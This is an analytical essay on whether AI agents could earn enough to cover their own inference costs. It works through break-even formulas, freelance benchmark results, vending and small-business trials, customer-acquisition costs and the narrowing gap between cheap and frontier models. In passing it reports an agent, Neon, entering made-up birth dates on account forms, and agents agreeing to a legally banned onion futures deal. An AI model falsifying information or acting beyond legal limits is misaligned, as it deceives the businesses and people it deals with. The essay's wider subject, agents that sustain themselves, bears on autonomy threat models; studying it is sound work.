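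Project Vend shows that an agent can sell goods for more than they cost, with some help. It is weaker evidence that an agent could support itself, because the customers worked for the AI company that supplied the model, and people sometimes had to step in. In one case, the agents agreed to fix the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, and a human colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

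Agents can also fail with customers nearby. In a newspaper's offices, one AI agent ran a large vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Small online businesses run by agents can go a long time without a sale. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000, mainly by selling a $39 guide to running agents. After two days, it had recorded 24 visitors and no revenue. The log mentions a similar AI-run business whose site still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

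There is also a market for services that other agents pay for by the call. AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* counted 96,056 services with measured use in the 30 days to 2 December 2026. Their 3.15 million calls were worth $74,931 at list prices, an average of 78 cents per service. At $5.60 per agent-hour, that would pay for about eight minutes of inference.

Three services accounted for three quarters of the total, and the rest averaged 19 cents each. Actual income could be lower, because the figures are calls multiplied by list prices, not payments received. Many of the services are probably simple programs that cost almost nothing to run, so some may still be profitable. But the whole market's income would pay for only about 19 agents to run round the clock.

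### Finding customers

The Remote Labor Index gives the agent 240 briefs from clients who have already decided what they want, but a new business has to find its clients first. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

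The profit formula can include this cost. If A is the average amount spent to win one job, expected profit per job with a single attempt is

pV − c − (1 − p)k − A

In the earlier example of a $100 job with no failure cost, an agent can spend up to $19.50 to win each customer if it uses the small model, and up to $60 if it uses the large one. If advertising costs $30 per customer, the agent loses $10.50 per job with the small model and makes $30 with the large one. So a higher success rate matters more when customers are expensive to find, because the agent pays for each customer whether or not the work succeeds.

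Repeat orders can make the small model profitable again. If a new customer costs $30 to win and orders five jobs, that cost falls to $6 per job. But a model that fails four times in five is unlikely to get those repeat orders.

Websites also try to keep automated visitors out, and banks and advertising companies require someone who can legally open an account. In the trial with 15 businesses, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Neon did more without help but twice entered made-up birth dates, which Fable 5.2 refused to do. An agent that follows the rules may need a person to set up its accounts, as the agent in Running Unattended did.

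A new agent also has no reputation. The freelancers that Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork. They had earned about $10 an hour there, less than half the $22 an hour that the index's projects paid. An agent without reviews might have to accept less than $22 an hour, at least at first.

Bidding for posted jobs would probably be easier than starting a business, because the clients are already looking for someone to hire. None of these trials was designed to test that. An agent whose owner already had regular customers would have an even better start, but it would depend on the owner for more than the initial money.

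### Does a larger model earn more?

Almost every model in these trials was at or near the frontier when it was tested, so the results provide little evidence about small models. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to showing that more capable models earn more when someone else supplies the jobs. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, too large a difference to be luck, though Fable 5's bigger budget may have helped. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by only five projects, which could easily be chance.

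Vending-Bench 2 is more favourable to cheaper models, since Sol made nearly as much profit as Astra at an eighth of the inference cost. But Sol is far from small enough to run on a laptop. A model's results could also differ greatly between year-long runs, depending on whether it went wrong early or found a good supplier in the first week, so five or six runs give only a rough average.

In the real businesses, cheaper inference would have reduced the losses but not brought in any customers. Even with free models, Bottleneck Labs' seven agents would have spent $360 and earned nothing. Fable 5.2's five businesses lost $1,013 before inference costs. A small model would at least let an agent with little money keep trying for longer.

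The sales are too few to rank the models reliably. At Fable 5.2's rate of one sale per $156, Astra's spending would have produced about three sales, so making none could be bad luck. Neon's would have produced nine, and it made one, which is harder to explain by chance. But each model tried only five business ideas, and nearly all of Fable 5.2's revenue came from two of them. A fairer comparison would give a small model and a large one the same business and advertising budget, and repeat the trial many times.

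## The lowest capability that breaks even

On a $600 freelance job, an agent that spends $2.34 per attempt breaks even if it succeeds once in about 250 tries, provided its failures cost nothing beyond the tokens. If each failure costs another $200, it has to succeed about one time in four. The capability an agent needs therefore depends much more on failure costs, and on how it finds customers, than on token prices.

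### Break-even on freelance projects

Both figures come from putting numbers from the Remote Labor Index into the break-even formula, p* = (c + k)/(V + k). The job price is the $633 average, rounded to $600, and the attempt cost is the $2.34 average that Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025. The table also gives the break-even rates for an agent that spends the full July 2026 cap, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5.

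| Failure cost | $2.34 per attempt | $50 per attempt | $150 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.4% | 8.3% | 25% |
| $50 | 8.1% | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| $200 | 25.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |

Scale Labs lists success rates for 15 agents, from 0.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 15.8% for Fable 5. At the 2025 cost, all 15 break even if failure is free. With a $50 failure cost, only Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 break even, and Opus 4.8 barely does, with a success rate of 8.33%. With a $200 failure cost, none does.

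The two best models probably cost more than $2.34 per attempt, though. If failures cost nothing, Fable 5 would break even at an average of $95 per attempt, Opus 4.8 at $50 and GPT-5.5 at about $38. If each failure cost $50, those limits would fall to $53 for Fable 5 and $4 for Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 would lose money even with free tokens. The Center for AI Safety set its caps so that most runs would finish below them, so Fable 5 may well have averaged less than $95, but Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have averaged less than $4.

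The $600 price is also too high, because the projects that agents completed in 2025 paid an average of only $231. At that price and $2.34 per attempt, the break-even success rate is 1% if failures cost nothing, 19% if each costs $50 and 47% if each costs $200. Gemini 2.5 Pro then falls short of even the 1% rate, and no model reaches 19%. Newer models may complete better-paid projects than the 2025 agents did, so the right price for them is probably between $231 and $600.

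The actual cost of a failure is harder to estimate, but the index's judges needed an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an agent's work with a freelancer's. If the agent had to compensate clients for that time at $60 an hour, each failure would cost $11.40. The break-even rate would then be 2.2% on jobs that pay $600, which nine of the 15 agents exceed, and 5.7% on jobs that pay $231, which only the three newest exceed. To break even on the $231 jobs, those three could spend at most about $27 (Fable 5), $9 (Opus 4.8) and $4 (GPT-5.5) per attempt.

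All of this assumes that the jobs arrive by themselves. If an agent pays A to win each job, the formula becomes

p* = (c + k + A)/(V + k)

Claude Fable 5.2 spent about $156 per sale when it ran real businesses. If an agent spent the same, each attempt cost $2.34, and failures cost nothing more, it would have to succeed on 26% of $600 jobs to break even. That is well above any model's success rate on the leaderboard. If each customer ordered five jobs, the break-even rate would fall to 5.6%, and the three newest models would break even.

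### A mix of short and long jobs

The Remote Labor Index has no good results for cheap models, so the example below uses made-up horizons to compare a small model with larger ones. The token costs are those calculated earlier for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and the success rates come from the Weibull formula with κ = 0.7.

| | Small | Middling | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
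| Time horizon | 2 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Tokens per human-equivalent hour | $0.36 | $1.43 | $6.76 |
| Success on a one-hour job | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| Success on a ten-hour job | 12% | 32% | 54% |

The rates for one-hour jobs roughly match Kryukov and Petrov's results on small programming tasks, where GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73% at its default setting and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 92%.

Suppose the agent receives ten one-hour jobs and one ten-hour job every day. Each pays $30 per human-equivalent hour, so a perfect agent would earn $600 a day. The agent gets one attempt at each job and works four times as fast as a person, so it is busy for five hours a day. Its server costs 50 cents an hour. The table gives net earnings per agent-hour, counting the idle hours, with the failure cost set as a share of the job price.

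| Failure cost | Small | Middling | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.83 | $12.35 | $11.73 |
| A third of the job price | $3.71 | $8.69 | $9.34 |
| Two thirds of the job price | −$1.41 | $5.04 | $6.96 |
| The full job price | −$6.54 | $1.39 | $4.58 |

The least capable model that breaks even is never the one that earns the most. When failures cost nothing, the small model breaks even, but the middling one earns the most. When a failure costs a third of the job price, the small model still breaks even, but the frontier model earns the most. At two thirds, the small model loses money, and the middling one is the least capable that breaks even.

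The frontier model becomes the better choice than the middling one once a failure costs more than about 16% of the job price. Differences between leading models can also be worth paying for. Signal65, an analyst firm, found that Fable 5.1 failed 7 of every 100 multi-step office workflows, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14. If a failed workflow loses its $100 fee and costs another $100, the lower failure rate would be worth $14 per workflow.

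So far the agent has accepted every job, which is a bad policy when it runs the small model. If a failure costs a third of the job price, the agent loses about $56 on an average ten-hour job, and turning those jobs down raises its earnings from $3.71 to $6.06 an hour. If a failure costs two thirds of the price, turning them down changes a loss into a profit of $4.61 an hour.

Turning jobs down can also change which model is best. At a failure cost of two thirds, the middling model earns $7.21 an hour if it does only the short jobs, slightly more than the frontier model's $6.96. The frontier model's main advantage was on long jobs, but at that failure cost it makes only about $4 on each one. An agent that can recognise long jobs from their descriptions and decline them can therefore get by with a noticeably weaker model.

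### Waiting for work

Eleven jobs a day is a lot for a new agent. Suppose the same set of jobs arrives less often, a failure costs a third of the job price, and the small model does only the short jobs. Before rent, each set brings in $157 with the small model, $221 with the middling one and $236 with the frontier one. With rent at $12 a day, the agent breaks even if a new set arrives at least every 13 days with the small model, every 18 with the middling one and every 20 with the frontier one.

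Agents often spend much more than that while they wait for work. In *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*, samiopenlife describes an agent that had almost no paid work and a budget of $30 a day, mostly for inference. At $30 a day, an agent would need a new set of jobs every five days with the small model and every eight days with the frontier model.

An agent can avoid most of this cost, because an ordinary program can check for new orders without calling a model. If the agent needs a model while it waits, for example to write bids, it could use a small one and save the large one for paid work.

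Speed matters mainly when the agent is busy. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, a typical run took 9.7 minutes with Opus 5 and 5.4 with Fable 5.1, which was just as accurate. An agent with a long enough queue could do almost twice as many jobs per hour using Fable 5.1.

The cost of finding customers is a much bigger obstacle to breaking even than idle time. If jobs arrived every day, the agent could afford to spend about $15 to win each job with the small model, $19 with the middling one and $20 with the frontier one. Fable 5.2's cost of $156 per sale is nearly eight times the highest of these. The average job in the example pays about $55, so at that cost the agent would lose money even if its model were free and never failed.

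To afford that cost, an agent would need each customer to order about eight jobs if it used the frontier model, or 11 short jobs if it used the small model.

### Starting the business

An agent could be capable of running a business at a profit but not of starting one. The forum analysis of agent economics treats founding a business as a single job of 160 human-equivalent hours, including building a website, arranging payments and finding the first clients. Using the Weibull formula with κ at 0.7, it estimates the chance of success at 0.8% for an agent with a ten-hour horizon and 16% for one with a 40-hour horizon.

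The analysis also allows ten attempts, which raises those chances to 8% and 83%. The single long job and the repeated attempts are both questionable assumptions, and they bias the estimates in opposite directions.

Founding a business involves many smaller jobs. If a payment page doesn't work, the agent can fix it without rebuilding the website. The last column below assumes that the same 160 hours are split into ten 16-hour parts and that the agent can try each part up to five times. It also assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the agent can tell when a part is finished.

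| Time horizon | One attempt at the whole job | Ten attempts at the whole job | Ten parts, up to five tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8% | 8% | 39% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 40 hours | 16% | 83% | 97% |

The forum analysis reaches the opposite conclusion about splitting. It calculates that ten agents with 40-hour horizons, each doing one part, would complete the whole plan only 2.6% of the time, because the failure rate in the Weibull formula is highest at the start of a job and each part starts a new job. But the 2.6% assumes that one failed part ruins the plan. For agents that trade services with one another, the same analysis allows retries of each transaction and finds that a chain of ten is almost certain to be completed. The same reasoning should apply to most of the work of founding a business.

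The rise from 16% to 83% over ten attempts assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is too optimistic. Suppose instead that half of all agents succeed on 32% of attempts, and the other half never succeed because they can't open the accounts they need. The average success rate per attempt is still 16%, but after ten attempts only 49% of agents have succeeded.

Samiopenlife's account suggests that failures do have common causes. The agent tried to earn money through five platforms, and within 40 days all five had become unusable for it. Its access key stopped working on one, another suspended its account, and a third limited how often it could post. On the two job markets, clients rejected every bid or no work appeared. A more careful sixth attempt might well have failed for the same reasons.

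GPT-6 Astra and other recent models reportedly have horizons of about a working week, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so that figure is uncertain. At that horizon, the forum analysis would give each model a 16% chance of founding a business. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money. If each had had a 16% chance of making a profit, the chance of all 15 losing money would have been about 7%, which is weak evidence that 16% is too high. The agents ran for 77 hours, or about 300 human-equivalent hours of work at four times human speed, but customers had only three days to find the businesses.

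The agents in that trial set up shops and bought advertising, but hardly anyone bought anything from them. A longer time horizon helps an agent finish its website but doesn't obviously help it find something people want to buy, so the 160-hour model probably measures the easier part of founding a business.

An agent also has to pass the start-up threshold only once, so it can use a different model for that than for its daily work. An attempt at the full 160 hours would cost about $1,080 in tokens with Fable 5, or $58 with Gemini 3 Flash. An owner could pay for the large model once, or set up the business personally, and then use a small model for routine orders. An agent started this way wouldn't have founded itself, but it could cover its own costs from then on.

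### Jobs that only a cheap agent would take

Small models that can't compete for well-paid work might still support themselves on poorly paid work. The LessWrong essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* claims that agents earning more than they spend will multiply and spread into every economic niche. A more modest version of the argument is that some work pays too little to cover the cost of running an expensive model, so only cheap agents will do it.

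The three-model example can show where such work would be. In the table, the job price varies, the failure cost stays at a third of that price, and each agent can turn down jobs on which it would lose money.

| Price per human-equivalent hour | Models that break even | Model that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2.91 | None | None |
| $2.91 to $3.59 | Small | Small |
| $3.59 to $5.49 | Small and middling | Small |
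| $5.49 to $9.40 | Small and middling | Middling |
| $9.40 to $26 | All three | Middling |
| Over $26 | All three | Frontier |

So there is a niche that only the small model can fill, but it pays very little. Even at the top of that range, the agent would clear less than $4 a day on its ten short jobs. It could earn more by running many jobs at once on the same server, if it could find that many.

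The middling model does best over the widest range of hourly pay, which includes both the $22 that the Remote Labor Index projects paid and the roughly $10 that the freelancers earned on Upwork. These boundaries depend on the invented horizons, but they suggest that an agent doing ordinary freelance work shouldn't assume it needs the best model available.

Some real work pays this badly. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or around 10 cents a post. Assuming a post is 1,500 tokens long, writing it costs about half a cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 7.5 cents with Fable 5. Any planning or research would probably use up the rest of the margin with Fable 5, while an agent running the small model could afford quite a lot of it. But a platform can easily stop paying for mass-produced posts.

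Customers can also do the cheapest jobs themselves with the same models. A client who can get a translation from a chatbot for a few cents has little reason to pay an agent to run the same chatbot. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

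The work that remains may suit larger models better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects asked for expert-level experience. A small model does worst on long jobs, so this shift would remove short jobs and add ones it can't do.

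SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts. After ChatGPT's release, in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, profiles, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. An agent with no reviews and low costs might benefit, although 7.8% is a modest change and a bad rating presumably still puts clients off.

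Cheap agents could probably fill some niches, but far from all of them. The most promising jobs are short, repetitive ones that either need more setup than a client wants to do or come in volumes too large to handle through a chatbot.

### Ample margins and missing customers

The forum analysis is more optimistic about capable agents. It considers an agent with a ten-hour horizon that sells ten-hour jobs for $1,500 and uses an AI checker. Each delivery costs $250, and would still cost only $568 if token prices more than doubled. The analysis argues that such an agent, once established, could survive almost any change in token prices. It estimates that a more capable version, with a 40-hour horizon and $6,000 jobs, would earn $2 million to $3 million a year.

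That argument depends heavily on the price of $150 an hour. At the $22 an hour paid by Remote Labor Index projects, a ten-hour job brings in $220, which is less than the $250 it costs to deliver. But the $250 figure is also out of date. With tokens at $3.38 per human-equivalent hour, the estimate for Opus 4.8, a delivery costs about $48. If 64.5% of deliveries are good, as in the earlier example with a checker, the agent makes an average of $94 per delivery before any failure costs. That margin is still ample, but far smaller in dollars than the forum analysis suggests.

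The bigger problem is the number of sales. By the forum analysis's figures, the more capable agent needs about 60 deliveries a month at $6,000 each. Fable 5.2's five businesses made a total of 11 sales, at an average of $63 each.

Sceptics, however, can point to agents that earned little or nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, seven agents made no sales to outside customers. The agent that samiopenlife describes spent $2,370 and earned $50, so it needed about 47 times the revenue to break even. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped much, because the agent had hardly any work to do.

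The forum analysis seems right that a capable agent could easily pay for its tokens if it had a steady supply of suitable jobs, but the sceptics also seem right that no current model has shown it can find those jobs by itself. The trials lasted days or weeks and often barred agents from contacting potential customers, so they don't show that agents can never do it. For now, though, an introduction to ten regular clients is worth more to an agent than an upgrade from a small model to a frontier one.

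### How the threshold moves

Falling token prices can have little effect on the break-even rate. On a $600 job with a $50 failure cost, cutting the cost of an attempt from $2.34 to 23 cents lowers the rate from 8.1% to 7.7%. Even free tokens would leave it at about 7.7%, because the failure cost alone sets a minimum of k/(V + k). Price cuts help most when an agent uses a lot of tokens. For an agent that spends $50 per attempt, a tenfold cut lowers the break-even rate from 15.4% to 8.5%.

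Improvements in cheap models matter more, because they raise the success rate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October performed about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. If freelance work followed the same pattern, then in early 2027 an open-weight model would match Fable 5's July success rate of 15.8%. However, progress in cybersecurity may not predict progress in freelance tasks such as logo design.

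On some tests the gap has almost closed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4%, and another Chinese model, Hunyuan Hy4, passed 41%, only six fewer tasks than Gemini. Kimi finished all the tasks in 61 hours and Opus 5.5 took 177, so an agent with plenty of work could complete nearly three times as many jobs per hour with Kimi as with Opus. An agent therefore has several suppliers to choose from near the top, though the Chinese models are not necessarily small.

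*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, argues that cheap models will keep catching up. It compares a leading model, whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" one whose budget stays at $1,000. It puts progress in algorithms at 2.8-fold a year and in hardware at 1.4-fold. Both models benefit from that progress, so the meek model's effective computing power grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leading model's about 14-fold.

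The leading model pulls ahead at first, but extra computing brings diminishing returns. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks roughly as a power of the computing used. With that part set to 1 at the start, and both models starting equal, the gap after t years is

3.9^(−at) − 14^(−at)

where a is a small positive number that describes how quickly more computing helps. The gap starts at zero, grows while the leading model improves faster, and then shrinks because both terms approach zero. If a is 0.15 (an illustrative value), the gap peaks at about 0.24 after three and a half years and falls to about 0.11 after ten.

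The argument's proponents are unsure whether it holds for models trained on synthetic or specially chosen data, which could learn more than how to imitate people, according to *AI* (2026), a research brief on the work from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A new training method could also reopen the gap. Their evidence from commercial models with fixed running budgets shows rapid convergence, but the data are sparse.

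Another difficulty for a self-supporting agent is that a small gap in loss between two models can still mean a large gap in their time horizons, the length of the jobs they can do. A model with half the error rate per step can do jobs about twice as long, however low both rates are. If a cheap model's error rate fell from 0.2% to 0.02% and an expensive one's from 0.1% to 0.01%, the gap between them would shrink by 90%, but the expensive model could still do jobs about twice as long.

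For jobs of a fixed length, though, the small model catches up. In the three-model example, the small and frontier models succeed on 12% and 54% of ten-hour jobs. If both horizons grew tenfold, those rates would be 65% and 89%, and if they grew a hundredfold, 92% and 98%. The frontier model could still do much longer jobs, but hundredfold growth would shrink its advantage on ten-hour jobs from 43 percentage points to six. If horizons double every four months, tenfold growth takes about 13 months.

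That may not be enough if customers stop wanting the same jobs. One online commenter points out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have made someone rich in 2011, when nothing else wrote nearly as well, but that a business built on it now would quickly lose to rivals with better models. Competition would also lower job prices, which these calculations hold fixed. The researchers concede that a small difference in performance can decide who wins a contest between opponents. Bidding for freelance work is partly such a contest, because the client picks only one bid. A small model that could do 92% of ten-hour jobs would comfortably pass the break-even rate but might still lose most bids to a model that could do 98%.
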